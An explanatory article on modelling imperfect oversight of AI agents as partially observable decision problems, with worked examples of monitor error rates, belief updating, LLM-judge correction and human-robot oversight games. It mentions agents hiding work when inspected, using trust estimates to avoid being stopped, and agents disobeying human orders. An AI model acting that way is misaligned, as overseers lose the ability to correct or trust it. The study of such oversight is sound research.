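# Imperfect oversight of AI agents as a partially observable decision problem

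## Background: deciding on signals about a hidden state

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps, such as planning, running programs, editing files and searching the web. An overseer is the person or automated monitor that judges this work and may approve, correct or stop it. Overseers rarely see exactly what an agent did, so they have to decide based on a log, a summary, some test results or a finished file.

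A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts over time, cannot see the state that matters, and receives signals whose probabilities depend on that state. Engineers and operations researchers developed the model in the 1960s and 1970s.

### What an overseer sees

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and then intervenes or leaves things alone. An intervention changes what there is to monitor next. The paper treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. A cue may be hidden, late or scattered over several systems. The overseer may also miss a cue that is on the screen, or notice it and misread it. In each case, the overseer then decides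 based on a wrong or incomplete idea of what the system did.

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count audits before deployment and investigations after an incident as oversight, along with live monitoring. According to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, it is now common to use a language model as the monitor, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts) or both. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which one can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

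In practice, people look at much less than they could. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents in their jobs. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did skimmed it. They checked the result afterwards, which was also hard. The agent produced a lot of code, which they understood only superficially because they had not written it. Each time they asked for a fix, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. To cope, some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. One developer still read every line. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the authors' employer. But these were heavy users in well-resourced organisations, and the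 authors expect people with less experience to do worse.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that closer attention to the log would only partly solve the problem. Its three user studies varied how an interface showed an agent's steps. With a verbose display of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display cut the time people needed to find errors, but attention to the agent's steps could also give people a reason to rely on the agent too much. How much an overseer perceives therefore depends partly on the agent and partly on the design of the interface.

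These problems get worse as the volume of agent activity grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than reviewers can follow. Reviewers start to trust outputs by default and approve repeated requests by reflex, and they may lose the skill needed to judge the work. Checking only final outputs saves time, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that it does not reliably catch errors. The paper also argues that testing before deployment cannot make up for this, because nobody can list every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take.

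Human review nevertheless remains the main check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. An agent's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review it needs. The same paper reports on two systems that differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, yet to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

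### From a Markov decision process to a POMDP

The simpler model, in which the decision-maker sees everything, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set S of states, for instance the possible conditions of a company's software;
- a set A of actions open to the decision-maker, such as accepting a change or rejecting it;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
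- a reward R(s, a), a number for how good or bad it is to take action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. If something in the past still matters, the modeller has to include it in the state. The decision-maker wants the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The discount can also represent uncertainty about the future, because the expected sum is the same if rewards count in full but the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ.

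A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy follows from the value V(s) of each state, meaning the expected discounted reward from there on if all later choices are optimal:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum runs over all next states s′.

A POMDP keeps these five parts and takes away the view of the state. In its place come two additions:

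- a set Ω of observations, the signals that the decision-maker can receive;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of signal o when action a has led to state s′.

The table of these probabilities is the observation kernel. It depends on the action, so the model can represent more or less careful inspection. For example, reading a file in full and glancing at its summary are separate actions with different probabilities. Any action may change the state, provide a signal, or do both, so the model has no separate category for actions that gather information. The decision-maker weighs the two effects together.

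*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is an early treatment of the problem. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) shows how to compute the best policy for a fixed number of steps. Its example is maintaining a machine whose internal condition the controller can judge only by its outputs. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) brought the approach from operations research into AI planning. The rest of this background mostly follows a fuller account by the same three researchers, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which opens with the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes mistakes a T-junction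 for an L-junction.

Papers in this tradition usually call the decision-maker "the agent", which is natural for a robot or an AI system that acts on incomplete information. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses the model this way, with the AI system as the decision-maker and its environment as the hidden state. In oversight, the decision-maker may instead be the person checking the AI, and the hidden state may be what the AI did.

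### The belief, and how a signal changes it

The crudest way to act without seeing the state is to choose each action from the latest signal alone. The robot would then do the same thing at all spots that look alike, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". The opposite extreme is to remember every action and signal. But a policy would then need an instruction for each possible history, and with three actions and two signals there are more than 60 million histories of ten steps.

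The way out is the belief: the probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to the hidden states, given everything observed so far. Write b(s) for the probability of state s. After action a and signal o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b), where the sum runs over all earlier states s.

The sum predicts the new state by applying the transition probabilities to the old belief, which allows for whatever the action may have changed. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) then corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states that make the signal likely and less to the rest. The divisor Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the signal, and it serves only to make the new probabilities add up to 1.

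A small example shows the correction at work. Take a coding agent that submits changes to a company's software, and suppose that 1% of its outputs are harmful: they open a security hole, say, or delete data. A monitor checks every output and either flags it or lets it pass. It flags 90% of the harmful outputs (its detection rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). All three figures are illustrative. The true output y is either harmful or harmless, the perceived output o is either "flag" or "no flag", and the observation kernel O(o | y) has four entries:

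| True output | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Before any signal, the overseer's belief that a given output is harmful is 0.01. The monitor flags it. Checking changes nothing about the output itself, so the prediction stage leaves the belief alone, and the correction gives:

0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.154.

The flag has raised the probability of harm from 1% to about 15%. This is far below the figure near 90% that many people expect, because most flagged outputs are harmless. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless outputs, which is 495. An overseer who opens all 585 flagged outputs will therefore find harm in fewer than one in six. If an output is not flagged, the overseer's belief that it is harmful drops to about 0.1%, since only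 10 of the 9,415 unflagged outputs are harmful.

The prediction stage matters when the hidden state persists from one step to the next. Suppose the overseer cares whether the code base contains anything harmful, and the first change passes without a flag. The overseer's belief that the code base contains harm is then about 0.1%. Now the agent adds a second change, again with a 1% chance of harm. Before the monitor checks it, the belief rises to about 1.1%, because the remaining doubt about the first change carries over. These doubts accumulate over a long run of unflagged changes.

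The belief can replace the whole history because of the Markov property. Given the current state, what happens next does not depend on the past, so old signals matter only for what they reveal about the current state, and the belief already includes that. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Two overseers who have read different logs but hold the same belief face the same decision, and nothing else in their logs would help either of them decide better.

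This holds only if the state includes every relevant fact that persists and the model's probabilities are correct. If the overseer does not know whether the agent errs 1% or 10% of the time, the error rate belongs in the state too, and a confirmed failure today should then raise suspicion of tomorrow's work. In belief terms, the reward for an action is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by b(s). Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, as if the decision-maker earned rewards merely for believing that things are good. They answer that a belief computed from correct transition and observation probabilities matches the true frequencies, so the expected reward is real. An overseer who overestimates the monitor's detection rate loses that assurance, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

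### Policies over beliefs, and what they cost to compute

A policy for a POMDP gives an action for every belief. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The decision-maker can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and places the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. With a single move left, opening a door makes sense only if the belief that the tiger is behind the other one exceeds 90%. With unlimited time and even odds at the start, the best policy is to listen until the decision-maker has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which brings the belief to about 97%. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference has to be five. A difference of four would already bring the belief to 92%, but the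 penalty for listening again is small compared with the penalty for opening the tiger's door.

Finding such policies is the hard part. A plan for several steps is a tree that starts with one action and then branches for every possible signal, with a further action at the end of each branch. With three actions and two signals, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Many of these trees are not the best choice at any belief, so an algorithm can discard them. Smallwood and Sondik showed that the value of any one tree is a linear function of the belief, so the best achievable value, plotted over all beliefs, is the bowl-shaped upper edge of a set of straight lines or flat planes. Value tends to be higher near certainty, where the decision-maker can choose an action to fit the state, and lower in the uncertain middle, which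 is why it can be worth giving up some reward to get information.

Discarding useless trees helps in many cases, but not in the worst ones. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* specifies that this result is about processes that run for a finite number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in that class, and complexity theorists expect that no algorithm solves all its instances in a reasonable time. The fully observed version can be solved in polynomial time. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, loosely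 attributes the difference to the growth in the number of conditional plans. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, most likely, no algorithm can carry out an optimal policy efficiently step by step, even after unlimited computation in advance.

None of this matters for the flagged output, where the belief is a single number, but it does when the state describes real software. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a code base give about a billion possible states, and the belief needs a probability for each.

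Special structure can make the problem tractable. Krishnamurthy (2012), in *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making*, studied a decision-maker who incurs a penalty for each look at a noisy process and must announce when the process has reached a target state. For two-state processes, under conditions the paper specifies, the best policy is a series of thresholds on the decision-maker's belief that the process is in the target state. In one example with four thresholds, the decision-maker looks every ten time steps while this belief is low, then every five, every three and every single step as it rises, and finally makes the announcement. In a second example, which violates the conditions, the best policy does not have this threshold form.

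## Three ways to set up the model: who decides and who is the sensor

A POMDP has one decision-maker. Everyone else is part of the environment and behaves according to fixed probabilities. To model oversight this way, researchers have to choose whether the overseer or the AI agent is the decision-maker, and that choice determines what is hidden and what counts as a signal. They have chosen differently, so "oversight as a POMDP" can refer to a model in which the overseer decides without seeing what the agent did, one in which the agent decides without knowing what the human wants, or one in which both decide, each with a partial view. The third is not strictly a POMDP, because it has two decision-makers.

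### The agent's own partial view is a separate matter

Researchers who build language-model agents also use POMDPs, for a purpose that is easy to confuse with oversight. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses them to distinguish the training of agents from older ways of training language models. In the older training, the language model sees a prompt, writes one response and receives one score, so the decision problem has a single step. An agent takes many steps and sees only part of the world it acts on. It can write text, which doesn't change the environment, or issue commands, which query a tool or change the environment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists what is hidden from such an agent: the full memory of the operating system, remote database tables and the state of the cloud infrastructure. The agent sees printed output,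 web responses and error codes.

This model has no overseer, but it can still be useful for checking an agent. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* uses it to examine an agent's beliefs separately from its actions. In the paper's test case, an agent that managed investments kept assigning a high probability to a market crisis while markets were fairly calm. The paper suggests that the "Crisis" state combined several kinds of uncertainty. It does not examine how well a person could follow the agent's work.

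Either the agent or the overseer can know more about what happened. Suppose a coding agent deletes a database table and receives only the reply "OK". The agent has the exact command in its context, though it may never have seen the table's contents. An overseer who reads the summary "cleaned up unused data" knows less than the agent, but an administrator with a backup of the table may know more. We therefore can't estimate how often the overseer is mistaken by measuring how reliable the agent's tools are.

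### The overseer decides

Here the hidden state is the agent's true output, its type (a fixed hidden property, such as the unknown error rate mentioned in the background), or both. The signals come from a monitor, a log or an alarm, and the overseer's actions include approving, inspecting and stopping. In the background's example of a flagged software change, only an output was hidden.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a numerical example of a decision about a hidden type. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. The proposal is hazardous if a shelf bracket is about to give way and safe otherwise, but the operator on the floor can't tell which. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. For this operator, going ahead is worth 430 on average if the proposal is safe and −840 if it is hazardous,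 while halting the robot is worth 0. The expected value of going ahead is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so the operator lets the robot proceed. Going ahead would break even if the chance of a hazard were 430 ÷ (430 + 840), or about 34%.

After the robot has acted, the operator sees alarms, blocked aisles and timing logs. Tong gives these probabilities:

| What the operator sees | If safe | If hazardous |
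|---|---|---|
| The load falls and blocks the aisle | 0% | 70% |
| The robot drops the item and causes a small spill | 0% | 20% |
| An ordinary retrieval, followed by instability | 5% | 10% |
| A retrieval 30% faster than usual, without trouble | 80% | 0% |
| A faster retrieval that is slightly misaligned | 15% | 0% |

This is an observation kernel. In four of its five rows, the operator can tell immediately whether there is a hazard. The middle row, an ordinary retrieval followed by instability, only raises the operator's belief in a hazard from 30% to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.035), or about 46%, by Bayes' rule. In Tong's model the hidden type persists from round to round, so the operator should halt the next proposal of this kind. But a halted robot produces no outcome, so the operator learns nothing about the hazard from that round. An overseer who stops an agent therefore loses information as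 well as the agent's output.

Several recent monitoring methods let the overseer's side decide without solving a POMDP. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a monitor follows an agent's run and decides when to intervene. It learns from complete runs, but in use it must decide from the steps so far, before the run's outcome is known. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers a fixed budget of human checks and many tasks, with the AI's reliability on each task unknown. Its algorithm learns where checks are most needed as it assigns them.

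*ProbGuard* (2025) looks similar but assumes that the current state is observed correctly. It uses a Markov chain over simplified descriptions of the environment's state to estimate the probability that an agent will stay within a safety rule, and the system can halt the agent or alert a human if that probability is too low. Because the model represents uncertainty only about future states, it cannot account for errors or gaps in a log, which are the reason for using a POMDP.

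Making the overseer the decision-maker has two weaknesses. First, the model must have a fixed reward for each combination of state and action, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people checking an agent judged whether a result was correct by subjective criteria that changed as they worked. Second, and more seriously, the agent is part of the environment, so the model assumes that its behavior doesn't depend on the overseer's policy for checking it. If the agent works more carefully or hides more when it expects an inspection, the model's probabilities depend on that policy, and a policy computed from fixed probabilities may be bad.

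### The AI decides and the human is the sensor

Reversing the roles produces a supervision POMDP, which Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) and Hadfield-Menell develops further in his 2021 thesis. The agent sees the state of the world, s, but not the human's preferences, θ, which stay fixed and form the hidden part of the POMDP's state. In the version the thesis analyses, θ is a list of weights on features of an action, such as its speed, cost or risk, and the reward is the weighted sum of those features.

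At each step the human orders an action, and the agent then decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The order changes nothing in the world by itself. It only provides evidence about θ, so the human's way of giving orders takes the place of the observation kernel. A perfectly rational human always orders the best action. A "noisily rational" human orders action a with a probability proportional to

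exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)),

where Q(s, a; θ) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. At β = 0 the orders are random, and as β grows the human makes fewer mistakes. Bad mistakes are always less likely than small ones.

Suppose a user cares either about speed or about reliability, and the agent starts with even odds. In each round the user orders a quick fix or a thorough one, and the order matches the user's real preference 80% of the time. After three orders for a thorough fix and then one for a quick fix, the odds are 16 to 1 that the user cares about reliability, a probability of about 94%. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the agent should do the thorough fix despite the latest order.

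The thesis generalises this. It defines obedience as the probability that the agent carries out the order, and the "autonomy advantage" as the expected extra reward compared with carrying out every order. An agent that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. If the agent's model of the human is correct and each step is independent of the last, the best agent averages θ over its current belief and takes the action that scores highest under that average. In expectation, this agent never does worse than one that always obeys, and always obeying is optimal only if the human always gives the best order. As orders accumulate, the agent's obedience falls towards the fraction of orders that are best. Milli and colleagues add that an error-prone human eventually gains more from such an agent but has to wait longer, because their orders are weaker evidence.

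All of this depends on the agent's model being right. The agent obeys too much if it overestimates the human's rationality and too little if it underestimates it. Hadfield-Menell shows that a cruder agent avoids this particular problem. It ignores its prior belief and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). A wrong β then multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

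Missing features do more damage. In the example, the user may have ordered a quick fix because the website was down. If the agent's model has no feature for urgency, it will treat a sensible order as a slip. Hadfield-Menell simulated agents that used the maximum-likelihood estimate and had too few features or too many, and compared them at three points:

- At the start, agents with missing features already disobeyed too often. Extra, irrelevant features made no difference.
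- After 10 steps, both kinds of error reduced the reward. Agents with extra features were too obedient and passed over mistakes they could have corrected.
- After 100 steps, the loss from extra features had disappeared. Agents with missing features never recovered and went on wrongly overriding the human.

When the agent's model is missing features, the autonomy advantage can be negative, so the human would be better off with an agent that simply obeyed. More data does not help, because no weighting of the features the agent has can express what the human cares about.

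Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether the agent's model is missing features. An agent that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate should follow almost any first order, since one order is nearly always consistent with some set of preferences. So the agent obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each order had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing features, and it should go on obeying. In the simulation, an agent with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. They conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

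The humans in these experiments are simulated, and their errors follow the formula above. The paper acknowledges that real people's errors do not. The model includes the agent's uncertainty about the human's wishes, but it leaves out an overseer who cannot see the agent's work. The simulated human chooses an order based on the true state of the world. A real overseer who has misread a log may consistently give wrong orders for an understandable reason, and this agent would attribute them to random error or strange preferences.

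Other researchers have kept the human as the sensor and changed what is hidden. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot collects objects under supervision and decides for each one whether to try alone or ask for help. The hidden state is the supervisor's trust in the robot. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes a family of such models, in which the human's actions are the observations. The experiments in *When To Seek Help* suggest that most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly in complex tasks, and that asking for help in complex tasks could raise trust. The robot's goal is good team performance, but an agent with a different goal could use the same trust estimates to work out how to avoid being stopped.

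*Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a post on the formal theory, drops the assumption that the evidence consists of orders. Its POMDP has a list of candidate reward functions instead of a single given one, and a learning process assigns them probabilities based on everything the agent has done and observed. The process may use questions and answers, or observations of people. This model covers more cases, but it predicts less until someone specifies how human behaviour depends on what the human wants.

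### When the reward exists but the agent cannot always see it

Feedback can also be missing because nobody is there to give it. Simone Parisi and four colleagues introduced the monitored Markov decision process (monitored MDP) in 2024 for such situations. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who scores an agent's work and then leaves the room. The agent no longer sees scores, but its task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would give the same scores if present.

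A monitored MDP combines an environment and a monitor. The environment has states, actions and rewards. The monitor has its own states, such as "on" and "off", its own actions, such as "ask to be watched", and its own rewards, which are often negative. The agent sees the state of both. At each step the environment generates a reward, and the monitor either shows it to the agent or shows nothing. The agent's objective is to maximize the discounted sum of all rewards from the environment and the monitor, including those it never saw.

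*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) explains that the reward is hidden in a monitored MDP, whereas the state is hidden in a POMDP. One can translate between the two by treating the unknown reward function as part of the hidden state, much as a supervision POMDP treats preferences. A separate monitored MDP model is useful because it describes when feedback is available and how the agent's actions affect its availability.

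*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a small example of why learning is difficult here. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin close by on the left and a large coin far away on the right. A button turns on the monitor, which reduces the agent's reward by 1 per step. With the monitor off, the agent still earns the rewards for the coins but cannot see them. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press the button first to learn this, which looks wasteful. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that untried actions have high rewards, then lower their estimates when they observe smaller ones. In the corridor, an agent that learns this way goes to the small coin and cannot see the reward, so it never lowers its estimate and keeps going back.

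Kazemipour and colleagues built an algorithm for this problem. In some episodes it tries to reveal rewards it has never seen. In the others it collects reward, assuming that any reward still unseen is as low as possible. On 48 small benchmark tasks, the algorithm did clearly better than the best earlier method on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

One task is a grid with a treasure worth 1, a snake worth −10, and some squares whose reward is also −10 but is never shown. Even when the monitor, while switched on, showed rewards only 5% of the time, the algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the snake and the squares with hidden rewards. The earlier method kept visiting those squares. With a model of the monitor supplied in advance, the algorithm needed 30% fewer steps on average.

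The paper also proves a limit on how many steps the agent spends performing noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing a reward that can be seen at all, so halving that chance doubles the limit. If some rewards can never be seen, there may be no way to learn the best policy, and assuming the worst is then a choice about how to act without knowing those rewards. This assumption protects the agent from the snake, but it also makes the agent pass up unseen squares that would have been good.

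These tasks are small enough for the agent to keep a count for every situation. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the counts with neural networks, which estimate unseen rewards from similar cases. Their simulated robot waters plants and can ask to be monitored, for a penalty of 0.2 per step. With a learned model of the reward, the robot soon stopped asking and watered the plants properly. A version that treated missing feedback as a reward of zero asked to be monitored all the time. A version that discarded steps without feedback asked only when it was about to water a plant.

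In another test, the robot received feedback in only one half of a room. It watered ordinary plants correctly in the other half too. But when the half without feedback also contained cacti, which it should not have watered, it watered them about as often as the plants, although they looked different to it. The next step was to train 500 reward models and choose policies that did well under the more pessimistic ones. Those policies watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often as before and another about half as often, while they watered ordinary plants somewhat more.

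The robot's mistake with the cacti plausibly illustrates what can happen when an agent that has learned from checked work moves on to work that nobody checks. But the model has two limits as a description of oversight. It assumes that the monitor is truthful, so feedback may be missing but is never wrong, which excludes corrupted reward channels. It also defines the goal as reward on every step, seen or unseen. The designer wants the agent to pursue that goal, but training may teach it a different one, as happened with the versions of the watering robot that mishandled missing feedback.

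### Both decide

In reality the agent may choose whether to ask, and the overseer may choose whether to look. When each acts on its own signals, the model is a decentralised POMDP if they share the same reward and a partially observable game if their rewards differ. Assistance games, in which a human can teach an agent what the human wants, and off-switch games, in which an agent chooses whether to let a human shut it down, also have two decision-makers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that a model with one decision-maker is also not enough for systems of several interacting AI agents.

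*The Oversight Game* (2025) models this choice with a simple interface. The AI either acts on its own ("play") or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. In one example, an AI system gives guests access to a smart lock, but the user's instructions don't specify who is on the guest list or how long the access should last. If the AI never asks, it violates the user's wishes on these two points with probabilities of 80% and 75%, with a penalty of 40 for each violation, and the expected reward is −32. If it asks at those two points and acts alone elsewhere, it loses 6 for asking and the expected reward is about +21. Tong describes the game as one in which both sides have full information.

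Tong's own model removes that and is set in the warehouse again. The robot can tell from its sensors whether its proposal is hazardous, but the operator cannot read them. Only the operator knows how much speed and safety are worth. Suppose the robot has detected the failing bracket, and asking carries a penalty of 100. The operator, who still puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, expects +49 from going ahead and would trust the robot even if it asked. The robot can predict this, so it goes ahead without asking, although the grasp has an expected value of −840.

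The robot and the operator want the same outcome and between them have all the information they need, but they haven't agreed on what the robot's question means. If the robot asks only when there is a hazard, and the operator knows this, the question is enough to make the operator halt the grasp. Tong calculates that this agreement is worth 96 on average, compared with a robot that never asks. A POMDP with one decision-maker cannot represent the agreement as a choice, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance. Here, the probability that the robot asks when there is a hazard is part of its policy, and the best policy depends on how the operator will respond.

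### Which questions each model can answer

A result from one of these models may not hold in another. For example, the theorem that a good agent sometimes disobeys describes what the agent should do if its model of the human is correct. An overseer deciding whether to permit such an agent would want to know whether the agent's list of features is complete. That fact is hidden from the overseer, so it belongs in a model where the overseer decides.

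| Who decides | What is hidden | Signals | Questions the model can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The agent's output or type | Flags, logs, alarms, outcomes | When should the overseer trust, inspect or stop the agent? | How will the agent adapt to the overseer's policy? |
| AI agent (supervision POMDP) | The human's preferences | The human's orders | When should the agent follow an order? | What if the human has misperceived the agent's work? |
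| AI agent (monitored MDP) | Some of the rewards | Rewards, when the monitor shows them | When is feedback worth its cost, and how should the agent act without it? | What if the feedback is wrong? |
| Both | Whatever each side knows and the other does not | Separate signals for each, and each other's actions | When should the agent ask, and what should the overseer conclude from a question? | What should one side do if it cannot predict the other's policy? |
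| AI agent, with no overseer in the model | The agent's environment | Tool results and error messages | How should the agent act on incomplete information? | What does an overseer perceive? |

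## Observation probabilities: from true output to perceived output

The kernel in the background's example had only four entries. Real reviewers make finer distinctions, and finer mistakes. Suppose that 90% of the coding agent's changes are correct, 9% are subtly wrong (the code runs but mishandles some rare case) and 1% are harmful. The monitor reads each change and returns one of three verdicts, with these illustrative probabilities:

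| True output | Looks correct | Looks faulty | Looks harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Harmful | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. Each row gives the probabilities of what the monitor perceives for one kind of true output, so its entries add up to 1. In the middle row, the monitor mistakes a subtly wrong change for a correct one 70% of the time.

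The overseer turns a verdict into a belief by applying Bayes' rule to that verdict's column, as before. For "looks correct", multiplying each entry by how common that kind of output is gives 0.81 for correct, 0.063 for subtly wrong and 0.0006 for harmful. This monitor's approval is therefore strong evidence against harm, whose probability drops from 1% to about 0.07%, but weak evidence against subtle mistakes, whose probability only drops from 9% to 7.2%.

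*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated a three-by-three matrix for each of nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The matrices record which labels each model tends to mix up, information that a single accuracy figure would hide.

The two-outcome case comes from merging rows and columns. Count "looks harmful" as a flag and the other two verdicts as no flag, and count correct and subtly wrong changes together as harmless. The detection rate is then the bottom right entry, 0.90. The false-alarm rate is the average of the two entries above it, weighted by how common the outputs are:

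(0.90 × 0.04 + 0.09 × 0.15) ÷ 0.99 = 0.05.

These are the rates from the background section. But the false-alarm rate now depends on the agent as well as the monitor, so a rate measured on one agent's work may be wrong for another's. If subtly wrong changes rose from 9% to 29% and correct ones fell to 70%, the same monitor would have a false-alarm rate of 7.2%.

The matrix does not describe how the monitor reaches a verdict, which is part of its appeal. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) studies controllers that use a neural network to interpret images and other raw sensor data. It is extremely difficult to model how the true state produces an image, so the paper treats the network's label as the observation. An overseer can likewise treat a monitor's verdict as the observation.

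### Noise averages out

A monitor is merely noisy if it makes random errors but its verdicts still occur at different rates for different kinds of output. With enough independent checks, the errors cancel out, making it possible to estimate how common harm is among many outputs or to determine whether a particular output is harmful.

Take the many outputs first. If h is the share of harmful outputs, the share that the monitor flags is, on average,

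0.90 × h + 0.05 × (1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.85 × h.

An overseer who sees 585 flags among 10,000 outputs can solve for h: (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.01. The true share is 1%, although the monitor flagged almost six times as many. If the number of flags rises to 925 after an update to the agent, the same calculation gives 5%. The overseer is inverting the two-by-two kernel and applying the inverse to the observed frequencies. The same method works with three kinds of output and three verdicts if the matrix has an inverse, as the one above does.

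The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. The paper's example is a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw scores are too high for a system that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for a better one, so uncorrected scores make weak and strong systems look more alike than they are. Correcting the scores requires estimating the judge's error rates on examples that humans have also graded. In one of the paper's cases, about 200 such examples are needed to estimate the true accuracy with an interval ten percentage points wide.

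The correction divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, a difference known as Youden's J, which is 0.85 in the example. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. With 10,000 outputs and a J of 0.85, chance alone moves the estimate of 1% by up to about half a percentage point either way. If the monitor flagged only 15% of harmful outputs and still flagged 5% of harmless ones, J would be 0.10 and the margin of error would be more than four percentage points, too wide to measure a rate near 1%.

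More data does not correct errors in the kernel. Suppose the real false-alarm rate is 6% and the overseer believes it is 5%. The estimate of harm then settles at about 2.2% when the truth is 1%. If the real rate is 4%, the estimate comes out slightly negative, so the overseer can at least see that something is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that one calibration can in principle serve for several models, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. The example of the subtly wrong changes shows how that condition can fail even if the monitor stays the same.

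The same inversion can correct noisy training feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) uses a confusion matrix for rewards to build a substitute reward that is correct on average. If the designer wants a reward of −1 for each harmful output and 0 for each harmless one but sees only the flags, then with the rates above, the designer should give about −1.12 for a flag and +0.06 for no flag. A harmful output then receives an average reward of 0.90 × −1.12 + 0.10 × 0.06, or about −1, and a harmless one receives an average of about 0.

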